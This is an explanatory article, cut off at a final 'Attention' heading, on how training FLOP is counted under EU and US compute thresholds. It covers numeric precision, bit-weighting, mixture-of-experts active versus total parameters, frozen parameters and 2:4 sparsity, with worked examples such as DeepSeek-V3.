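# Counting training FLOP across numeric precisions, mixture-of-experts and sparse models

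## What a training FLOP count is and how it is made

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or one multiplication of numbers stored in a form of scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and some for the exponent. Researchers use the total to compare models across companies and years. Lawmakers in the European Union and several US states use it to decide which developers have special duties. Developers and outside analysts work out the total either from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from the chips used and how long they ran.

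A FLOP count measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures a chip's speed. Writers use "FLOPS" for both, so readers have to check which one they mean. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a common training chip, at 989 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 320 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, which is why developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

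Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running sum. Counting each multiply-add as one operation or two changes the total by a factor of two. Many chips do both in a single step, called a fused multiply-add, and some papers report their compute in these combined steps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a large public database of AI models, counts each multiply-add as two FLOP because chip makers usually report speeds that way, according to its documentation, *Estimation*. An analyst who counted one FLOP per multiply-add for the model, but took the chip's speed from the manufacturer's data sheet, would get a total from the model half as large as the total from the chip's speed.

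### Counting from the architecture

The simplest case is a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Almost all the parameters sit in matrices. When a token passes through a layer, the computer multiplies a list of input numbers by one of these matrices. Each output is a sum of the form

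y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

so each weight w takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 4.2 million weights and costs about 8.4 million FLOP per token. Across the whole model, this forward pass costs 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights to reduce the model's error. For each matrix, the computer calculates how each weight affects the error and how each of the layer's inputs affects it. The preceding layer needs the second result for its own calculation. Each of the two calculations takes one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per parameter per token, twice as many as the forward pass. Updating the weights adds very little, because the computer does it only once for each large batch of tokens.

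Adding 2 and 4 gives the standard formula for training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats. One language model in the Commission's examples made 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, which the Commission counts as about 10 trillion tokens.

The Commission's Model A shows the formula at work. It is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

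C ≈ 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

Model C in the same list has only 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many. Its total is still higher, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because the count depends on the amount of training data as well as model size, and its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

By the same derivation, generating text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, because it uses only forward passes. This matters in EU law. When providers check a model against the higher of the Commission's two thresholds, the Commission wants them to include the forward passes that generate synthetic training data, unless the data are publicly accessible.

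6ND is an approximation. It overcounts a little because it includes the embedding, a table of parameters where a language model looks up each token, and Epoch AI assigns this lookup zero FLOP. It also undercounts because it leaves out part of attention, the operation a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) uses to relate each token to the ones before it. Attention compares tokens with each other, so part of its FLOP count depends on the length of the text and not on the number of parameters.

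The size of the undercount depends on the text's length in tokens, L, and the model's width, w, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. A standard transformer layer has about 12w² parameters and so uses about 24w² FLOP per token in the forward pass. Attention, which compares each token with the earlier ones in the text, adds about 2Lw FLOP per token on average, or L/(12w) times as much. For a width of 4,096 and texts of 8,192 tokens, attention adds about a sixth to the 6ND count. With texts of 131,072 tokens, it adds more than two and a half times the 6ND count.

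The Commission limits the formula to "large" dense models, but it seems to define "large" by the wrong quantity. Its guidelines call a model large if the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. By the calculation above, the width should be compared with that twelfth instead. The Commission's test excludes practically nothing, because one twelfth of a million-token context is about 83,000 and even small language models have hundreds of millions of parameters. A developer who trains mostly on long texts would do better to count attention separately. For ordinary pre-training on shorter texts, 6ND is close enough for most purposes.

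### Counting from the hardware

The second method needs no knowledge of the model's design. The Commission writes it as

C = N × L × H × U

- N is the number of chips.
- L is the time they ran, in seconds.
- H is the peak performance of one chip, its maximum theoretical speed in FLOP/s.
- U is utilisation, the average share of that peak which the chips achieved.

N is the number of chips here, but in the formula 6ND it is the number of parameters. Both usages are common. The Commission writes P for parameters to avoid confusion, but most technical papers do not.

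Model B on the Commission's list, an image generator, took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. That figure already combines N and L, and multiplying it by 3,600 gives 7.2 × 10⁸ chip-seconds. The Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50%:

C ≈ (7.2 × 10⁸) × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If the chips are of different types, H is an average weighted by the number of chips of each type.

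Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation. But the developers of many commercial models have published neither the parameter count nor the number of training tokens, so outsiders have to use the hardware method.

### What depends on the count

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which are models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act does not set a compute threshold for these models, so the Commission's guidelines use more than 10²³ FLOP, combined with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. Model A falls about a quarter short of that threshold, and would have crossed it with 4.4 trillion training tokens instead of 3.3 trillion.

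The 10²³ figure is only indicative, so a model that can only transcribe speech stays outside the class even at 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission first proposed 10²², as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* points out, and raised it tenfold in the final text. The Commission explained that several of the smaller models behind its first proposal came from academic and non-profit groups, and that it did not consider them representative of what the Act should cover.

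The second EU threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, is in the Act itself and has greater consequences. Above it, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and classes it as posing systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. In practice, the provider has to estimate the count before the main training run starts, from planned tokens and chip-hours. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the count, but it bears the burden of proof.

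Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach these duties up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ compute threshold by delegated act, without a new law. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold appears unchanged as of early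 December 2026.

In the United States, the main threshold is 10²⁶ operations. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier-model laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", and New York's RAISE Act uses the same number. California's total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

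California's number may change too. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definition. Under the statute, as quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department is to favour definitions that are simple to apply, that developers can check before training and that outsiders can verify. In November 2026 the state also recommended baseline safety standards that would bind all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but these recommendations are not law.

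The details of counting matter more the closer a model is to a legal threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. At that level, a twofold difference in the count changes nothing under any of these laws. But Bertuzzi also wrote that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months, and for a model near 10²⁵ FLOP, a twofold difference can decide whether the duties apply.

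### Who sets the counting rules

The thresholds themselves say little about how to count. Four documents fill in the detail, and none of them is binding law.

The oldest is *Measuring Training Compute*, a 2024 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier AI developers. It recommends principles that allow either method, though it describes counting from the architecture as more precise. The principles also allow developers to leave out small items such as the embedding, as long as the omissions together change the total by less than 5%.

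The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are the closest thing to official rules. They do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has committed to enforcing the Act based on its own interpretation, so a provider that counts differently should expect to defend its method.

It is unclear whether a newer version of the guidelines exists. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. But the content it describes, including the 10²³ threshold, matches the text the Commission issued on 18 July 2025. The European Commission's web page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, still described the 2025 guidelines in spring 2026, with no sign of a replacement. The most likely explanation is that the law firm got the year wrong.

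The third document is a study by outside experts, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), which the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) published in October 2025 in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. It examines estimation methods and how a regulator might verify the results, and it is advice to the Commission, not the Commission's position. The last is Epoch AI's documentation, which has no legal standing but determines the figures in a database that researchers and journalists often cite. The four documents are not fully independent. Jaime Sevilla, who co-wrote the JRC study, co-founded Epoch AI, and the Commission drew on a pool of experts that the JRC convened when it wrote its guidelines.

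All four use the same basic arithmetic, but it leaves three choices open. The first is whether to adjust for precision or count an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers. The second is which parameters to include in 6ND when a model uses only some of them on each token. The third is what utilisation to assume in the hardware formula, since outsiders can rarely observe it.

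## Numeric precision: whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one

The formula 6ND has no term for precision. A developer who trains a model with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones performs the same number of operations but needs roughly half the chip time. A legal threshold could count every operation once, or it could give less weight to operations on shorter numbers. The Commission, its outside experts, the Frontier Model Forum and Epoch AI all count every operation once, while US export controls on chips weight operations by bit length.

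### What the formats store

A floating-point format uses one bit for the sign and splits the rest between the exponent and the significand, which holds the number's digits. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more significand bits give finer steps. An integer format such as INT8 has no exponent and stores only whole numbers.

| Format | Bits for sign, exponent, digits | Largest value | How it stores π |
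|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.1415927 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.140625 |
| FP8 (E4M3 version) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 3.25 |
| FP4 | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 3 |
| INT8 | whole numbers only | 127 | 3 |

FP16, an older 16-bit format, has finer steps than BF16 but cannot go above 65,504.

FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Developers make it usable by adding scale factors. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a technical report from NVIDIA, describes a format in which each block of sixteen FP4 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, and the whole matrix shares a further 32-bit factor. A "4-bit" number in this format therefore takes about 4.5 bits.

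Shorter numbers make chips faster for two reasons. A chip can move twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers through the same memory and wiring. The circuits that multiply shorter numbers are also smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. Erben and colleagues, the Commission's outside experts, estimate that each halving of the bits typically doubles the speed, but this is only a rough rule. NVIDIA's GB200 chip multiplies matrices twice as fast in 8-bit formats as in BF16, and four times as fast in 4-bit formats. Its GB300 is six times as fast in 4-bit formats as in BF16, and on both chips a 6-bit format is no faster than an 8-bit one.

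Developers usually train a model in mixed precision, with a short format for the large matrix multiplications, which make up nearly all the operations, and longer formats where rounding would do damage. In NVIDIA's 4-bit method, the chip multiplies 4-bit inputs but adds up the products in higher precision. Attention and the embedding stay in BF16 or FP32, and the software keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32 because most updates to them are tiny. Adding 0.001 to a weight of 3 changes nothing in FP4, where the next value up is 4, but in FP32 a thousand such updates add up to 1.

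### The equal-counting rule

The European Commission says that "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision". The rule applies whether the provider counts from the architecture or from the hardware. Erben and colleagues recommend the same rule, with FP32, FP16 and FP8 as examples. They argue that models trained with the same number of FLOP differ only marginally in capability, whatever the precision.

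The Frontier Model Forum's first principle is to count operations equally whatever their precision, and it explicitly includes integer operations. The Forum argues that the total number of operations is the main driver of capabilities, though it concedes that the computer's workload may differ with precision. Epoch AI applies no multiplier for precision in its database, and for some older models it records integer operations in place of floating-point ones.

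This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Erben and colleagues built their guidance on the Forum's brief and neither document cites an experiment to support the claim about capability.

Equal counting does have practical advantages. A provider can estimate the total before training from the number of parameters and tokens, without knowing which format each layer will use. It can also change formats during training without redoing the calculation.

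The drawback is that a fixed threshold takes less chip time to reach as formats get shorter. Moving from BF16 to FP8 roughly halves the time needed for 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Does precision change what a model can do?

*Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), by Kumar and colleagues, was an early attempt to measure the effect. They fitted a formula to 465 training runs, with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, and found that lowering the precision had much the same effect as removing parameters. Assuming that the compute an operation uses is proportional to its number of bits, they estimated that the best precision for a given compute budget was about 7 or 8 bits, which suggested that 4-bit training was an inefficient use of compute.

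Newer methods have made 4-bit training work at a larger scale. NVIDIA researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model twice on 10 trillion tokens, once mostly in FP4 and once in FP8. By the 6ND formula, each run took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The 4-bit model's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was less than 1% above the 8-bit model's for most of training and slightly more than 1.5% above it by the end.

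The two models got similar scores on most benchmarks:

| Benchmark | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| Mathematics, average | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual, average | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Code, average | 59.52 | 56.67 |

The researchers suspect that the lower score on code is noise. That may be right, but then the higher multilingual score could be noise too.

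Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, made a harder comparison, against a BF16 baseline. They trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion, about 3 billion of them active for each token, on 1 trillion tokens each. With an improved 4-bit method, the final training loss was less than 1.2% above the baseline for the dense model and less than 0.81% above it for the mixture-of-experts model.

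Neither team managed to train entirely in FP4. NVIDIA kept 16% of the main matrix-multiplication layers in BF16, and Agrusa and colleagues kept the last 15% of the network in BF16. When Agrusa and colleagues used FP4 for every layer of the dense model, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. They also found that weaker methods often looked better at first, and that the ranking settled only well after 150 billion tokens. Short experiments are therefore a poor guide to 4-bit training, and the 2024 study used at most 26 billion tokens per run.

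A loss gap of 1.5% sounds marginal, but loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small gap can correspond to a lot of compute. The Chinchilla formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022, gives a rough conversion:

loss ≈ 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The predicted loss for a model with 12 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens is about 1.94. A developer who accepted a loss 1.5% higher could cut the model and the data by about 30% each, which would halve the compute. By the same calculation, the 1.2% gap for the 8-billion-parameter model is equivalent to a reduction in compute of about a third. These figures are rough, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to different models and data. NVIDIA's researchers also found that switching to BF16 for the last part of training narrows the gap.

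Judged by loss, counting 4-bit operations the same as higher-precision ones may therefore overstate a run's effective compute by a factor of up to about two, though the benchmark scores suggest a smaller effect. Both studies come wholly or partly from NVIDIA, which sells the chips that make 4-bit training fast. The larger experiment used about one-fourteenth of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's higher threshold, so neither is direct evidence about models at that scale.

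Most developers may not train in 4 bits for some years. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) looked at 837 notable models released since 2008 and identified the training format of 272. FP16 and BF16 each reached half of new models after about three years and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it will be standard by around 2028, and 4-bit training may follow. The largest developers may be ahead of this schedule, because the early models in a new format tended to be among those trained with the most compute that year, and many recent leading models are missing from the data because their developers published too little about them.

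### Weighting operations by their bits

The main alternative is a bit-weighted count, which multiplies each operation by the number of bits it works on. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the US agency that administers export controls, uses this approach for the speed of chips. Its rule restricts exports of AI chips to China and a number of other countries according to a score called total processing performance (TPP):

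TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-adds per second, and the 2 counts each multiply-add as two operations. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication, so a 32-bit running sum does not raise the score. An H100 gets almost the same score in both of its main training formats:

- FP16: 989 trillion FLOP/s × 16 bits ≈ 15,800
- FP8: 1,979 trillion FLOP/s × 8 bits ≈ 15,800

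Both are more than three times the rule's main threshold of 4,800. A chip reaches that threshold with 300 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the rule by designing a chip for shorter numbers. When a chip's scores differ between precisions, the Bureau uses the highest. A GB300, for example, is six times as fast in FP4 as in BF16 with a quarter of the bits, so its FP4 score is 50% higher.

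To apply the same idea to training compute, a regulator would first have to choose a reference format. With BF16 as the reference, each operation would count as its bit length divided by 16. The effect on a threshold of 10²⁵ would be:

| Format of the whole run | Weight | Bit-weighted count of a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | FLOP needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 2 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
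| BF16 | 1 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| FP8 | 0.5 | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| FP4 | 0.25 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁵ |

A developer could bring a 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP model below the threshold by training it in FP8 instead of BF16, with little or no loss of capability. Changing the reference to FP32 would matter just as much, because it would halve the weight given to each format, and a BF16 run would then need 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the threshold.

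Mixed precision would make the count harder to produce. NVIDIA's 4-bit run used 4-bit inputs for 84% of the main layers and 16-bit inputs for the rest, which averages about 5.9 bits if the layers are of similar size. A provider would have to keep records for each layer and training phase, and the regulator would have to decide whether the shared scale factors count as bits.

The number of bits is also a poor measure of lost capability. Weighting operations by bits would cut the count for Agrusa and colleagues' dense model by almost two thirds compared with BF16, but the gap in loss corresponds to about one third of the compute. For NVIDIA's model, it would cut the count by about a quarter compared with a run entirely in FP8, but the gap in loss corresponds to half of the compute.

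Bit-weighting suits export controls because the government wants to limit a chip's capacity and cannot know which format the buyer will use. A bit-weighted training count would track chip time, and so roughly the cost of the hardware. The EU threshold is meant to identify capable models, and counting all operations equally is better for that purpose, at least down to 8 bits.

### Integer operations

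Counting all floating-point formats equally leaves open whether integer operations count. Article 3(67) of the AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Read literally, this excludes multiplying two integers, whereas California's law also covers integer operations. The literal reading also includes storing a floating-point number, which none of the counting methods includes.

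Researchers have developed ways to train transformers with INT8 multiplications, so the gap is not purely theoretical. A provider that used one would probably fail if it argued that most of its training compute falls outside the Act's definition, because the Commission's guidelines refer to "all operations" and INT8 training still involves floating-point numbers, for example in the scale factors. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds. Still, the guidelines do not mention integers, and adding a word to cover them would remove the doubt.

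There is little technical reason to treat low-precision floating-point numbers and integers differently. Doubling the non-negative FP4 values gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12, so an FP4 number with a scale factor is in effect a small integer with a scale factor.

A US rule from January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), used a broader definition. It would have required a licence to export the weights of certain models trained with 10²⁶ or more "operations". It defined these as mathematical operations used in training, regardless of implementation and hardware limitations, and did not restrict them to floating-point numbers or to any precision. The Bureau's worked example arrives at 6ND, but it counts each multiply-add as two FLOP "assuming floating point arithmetic". The Bureau gave no conversion for integers, so a developer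 using integer arithmetic could have argued for 3ND. The rule never became a working standard, and AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct.

### BitNet and one-bit weights

In BitNet, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, the weights in the main layers are each either +1 or −1 when the model uses them, so additions and subtractions can replace multiplications. Erben and colleagues suggest that this could reduce the training formula from 6ND to as little as 0.16ND.

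They get this figure from energy use. For a model with 30 billion parameters, they give 7.66 picojoules for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and 0.20 for BitNet. They divide 6 by the ratio of the two, which is about 38. The unit is probably wrong, because one 16-bit multiplication on a modern chip takes well under a picojoule, but this does not affect the ratio.

The larger problem is that using less energy doesn't mean performing fewer operations. Adding two 8-bit integers takes far less energy than multiplying two 16-bit numbers, but each is one operation. If energy determined the count, an FP8 operation would also count for less than an FP16 one, which would contradict the equal-counting rule in the same report. Erben and colleagues also describe 0.16ND as an estimate of inference compute (the compute for running a finished model), although the 6 in 6ND includes the backward pass of training.

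The backward pass matters because much of BitNet's training stays in higher precision. Wang and colleagues store the gradients (which show how to change each weight), the optimiser's records and a master copy of the weights in high precision. They convert the weights to +1 or −1 only when the model uses them.

Erben and colleagues' own advice for such models is to count the operations that the computer actually performs. For each weight and token, that gives approximately:

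- 1 operation in the forward pass, an addition or subtraction instead of a multiply-add.
- 1 operation to calculate how the layer's inputs affect the error, for the same reason.
- 2 operations to calculate how the weight affects the error, because this step multiplies gradients by activations (the layer's inputs) and does not use the one-bit weights.

The total is about 4ND. On a chip without special circuits for one-bit weights, the software performs ordinary multiplications by +1 and −1, so the count stays at 6ND. A model that reaches 10²⁵ FLOP under 6ND would have about 6.7 × 10²⁴ under 4ND and 2.6 × 10²³ under 0.16ND. A provider that used the energy-based formula would understate its training compute by a factor of at least 25.

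## Mixture-of-experts and sparse models: which parameters count

The formula 6ND assumes that a model uses all its parameters on every token, but many of the largest open-weight models do not. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Including the experts that a token skips can raise the FLOP count more than tenfold.

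### How a token passes through an MoE layer

A standard transformer layer consists of attention and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and holds most of the layer's parameters. An MoE layer replaces the feed-forward network with experts, which are smaller networks of the same kind. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model with 256 of these experts in most layers, plus a shared expert that processes every token. Each token goes through four steps:

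1. The token arrives as a list of 7,168 numbers. A small matrix called the router turns the list into 256 scores between 0 and 1, one for each expert.
2. The software adds a correction to each score, which it lowers for experts that have been receiving too many tokens and raises for those receiving too few. It then picks the eight experts with the highest corrected scores.
3. These eight experts and the shared expert each process the list.
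4. The layer adds up the results. The uncorrected scores determine how much weight each of the eight experts gets.

Different tokens may go to different experts, so training uses and adjusts practically all the model's parameters, but each token uses only a small share of them. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) gives the experts in one layer a total of 11.3 billion parameters, or about 44 million each. A token uses nine of these experts, eight chosen for it and one that every token uses. Together they have about 400 million parameters, or 3.5% of the layer's expert parameters. The share for the whole model is higher, at 37 billion out of 671 billion, because every token also goes through attention and a few ordinary layers.

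An expert that a token skips performs no multiplications for that token, in either the forward or the backward pass. N in 6ND must therefore be the number of active parameters, as both Epoch AI and Erben and colleagues state. The router adds 1.8 million parameters per layer, about 0.3% of the layer's active parameters. The Frontier Model Forum lists the router among the items that developers may leave out.

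### Active and total parameters

The European Commission's version of the formula, 6PD, uses total parameters and covers only dense models. An MoE provider has to use the more general formula instead:

C = number of passes × operations per full pass

A full pass (one forward and one backward) through an MoE model takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Training FLOP is therefore again about 6ND, where N counts only the active parameters.

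DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

- Active parameters: 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Total parameters: 6 × (671 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The two results are on opposite sides of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Only the first is possible, because DeepSeek's chips could not have performed 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the hours they ran, even at peak speed.

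DeepSeek has also disclosed the figures for its 2026 models, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026):

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens | 6ND, active | 6ND, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
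| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 748 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |

Both 2026 models would pass even the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP if the count used total parameters. Counting only active parameters puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro below the European threshold, but only by 3%.

DeepSeek gives two active parameter counts for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 8 billion per token when the model reads a prompt and 16 billion when it writes. The model skips most of the upper half of the network for prompt tokens because it does not have to predict what follows them. In training it has to make a prediction after practically every token, so the right number is almost certainly 16 billion. The total parameter count includes 196 billion in a memory called Engram. The model looks these up in tables, much like an embedding, so they add very little to the FLOP count.

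### The objection that total parameters add capability

Counting only active parameters measures the computation correctly, but it may understate what a model can do. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained MoE models with different shares of inactive experts. For the same training compute, models with a larger share of inactive experts reached a lower loss. The best sparser models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so the same compute covered more training tokens.

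*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) found the same pattern in models with up to 79 billion total parameters. For a budget of 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the fitted loss kept falling as the share of inactive parameters rose to 98.5%, the highest share the data covered. A developer just below a legal threshold could therefore improve a model by adding experts without raising its training FLOP count.

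Hardware limits how far a developer can take sparsity. Very sparse models need more memory and more communication between chips, so the chips spend less of their time calculating. When Sarkar and colleagues fixed the hardware and time at four servers for five days, instead of fixing the FLOP, a less sparse model did best, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest model's. A lower loss also does not help equally with every task. Abnar and colleagues found that among models with the same loss, the sparser ones did worse on reading comprehension.

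The objection still matters in practice. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek-V3 did better on multilingual, coding and mathematics benchmarks than Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta with 11 times as many active parameters. Llama's count is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the law presumes systemic risk for Llama but not for DeepSeek-V3.

Counting total parameters would not solve this, because data quality and training methods matter too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, beat DeepSeek-V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks with fewer total parameters (284 billion versus 671 billion) and fewer active ones (13 billion versus 37 billion).

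Erben and colleagues point out that the threshold does not have to be perfect, since the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using compute as one of several triggers for testing a model's capabilities directly. A regulator that worries about sparse models can test them or lower the threshold, which seems better than counting operations that no chip performed.

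### MoE models built from existing models

A developer can also build an MoE model by using models it has already trained as the experts. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the FLOP of the largest one, so a combination of ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each would count as 10²⁵ FLOP, not the 10²⁶ total. They argue that a combination mostly draws on capabilities its parts already have.

Under the Commission's guidelines, by contrast, a developer that integrates existing weights into a new model should include the compute used to train those weights, which gives 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also includes the training compute of pretrained models used as components. If a developer combines separately trained models and then trains them further, the Frontier Model Forum treats them as one model, "with all the resulting computation".

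The choice of counting rule can determine whether the EU's duties apply. Ten models of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would stay below the threshold under the rule proposed by Erben and colleagues, but would exceed it under the Commission's rule, which adds them up to 5 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could use their rule to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, though they see no evidence of this so far.

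Their rule also fits badly with their advice on merging, where a developer averages the weights of several models into one set. For a merged model, they add up the compute of all the original models and count any shared starting point once. Ten independently trained models would thus count as 10²⁶ FLOP if the developer averaged them, but as 10²⁵ if it kept all ten as experts, even though keeping them as experts retains more of what the training produced.

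The merging rule would also work for MoE models. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, makes ten copies and trains each copy with another 10²⁴ FLOP. The base counts once and the ten additions count in full, for a total of 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Any joint training afterwards is added to this total.

### Frozen parameters

Developers sometimes freeze part of a model, for example when they add image recognition to a finished language model. Frozen parameters still process tokens, but training does not change them. The computer can skip calculating how each frozen weight affects the error, which saves 2 of the usual 6 FLOP. Erben and colleagues therefore give this formula:

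C = (2 × active parameters + 4 × total parameters) × D

Here, "active" parameters are those that training changes, not those that a router selects. Inserting DeepSeek-V3's reported 37 billion active and 671 billion total parameters would give 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twelve times too much. For an MoE model with frozen parts, both terms should include only the parameters that each token uses.

The formula can also overcount, because it assumes that the backward pass goes through the frozen layers. If they all come before the first trained layer, the backward pass can stop before reaching them, and they use only 2 FLOP per parameter per token. For a dense model with 8 billion frozen parameters and 2 billion trained ones, the formula gives 44 billion FLOP per token, but the actual count is about 28 billion if the frozen layers come first.

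### Multiplications by zero

A model's weight matrices can also be sparse. In 2:4 sparsity, two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, and some chips can skip the multiplications by these zeros. Erben and colleagues count only the operations on non-zero weights. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count multiplications by zero if the hardware performs them. They worry that developers will exploit any rule that leaves out part of the work.

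There is no disagreement about multiplications that the chip really skips. The rules diverge when the software sets weights to zero and the chip multiplies by them anyway. If every matrix in a model has the 2:4 pattern and N includes the zeros, the count is:

- 3ND under the experts' rule, since half of the weights are zero.
- 6ND under Casper and colleagues' rule on an ordinary chip.
- 4ND or 5ND under Casper and colleagues' rule on a chip that can skip zeros.

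The last figure is above 3ND because the chip can halve the work in only some steps. The forward pass takes 1 FLOP per weight instead of 2. Computing the gradients of the inputs takes 1 if the pattern also holds down the columns of the matrix, and 2 otherwise. Computing the gradients of the weights still takes 2 because, as with BitNet, this step does not use the weights themselves.

The Commission's counting rules do not mention zeros, but its general formula refers to operations performed, which is closer to Casper and colleagues' approach. The drawback of counting operations performed is that the same model gets a different count on a different chip. The dispute has had little practical effect so far, because developers mostly use 2:4 sparsity to speed up models that are already trained.

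### Attention

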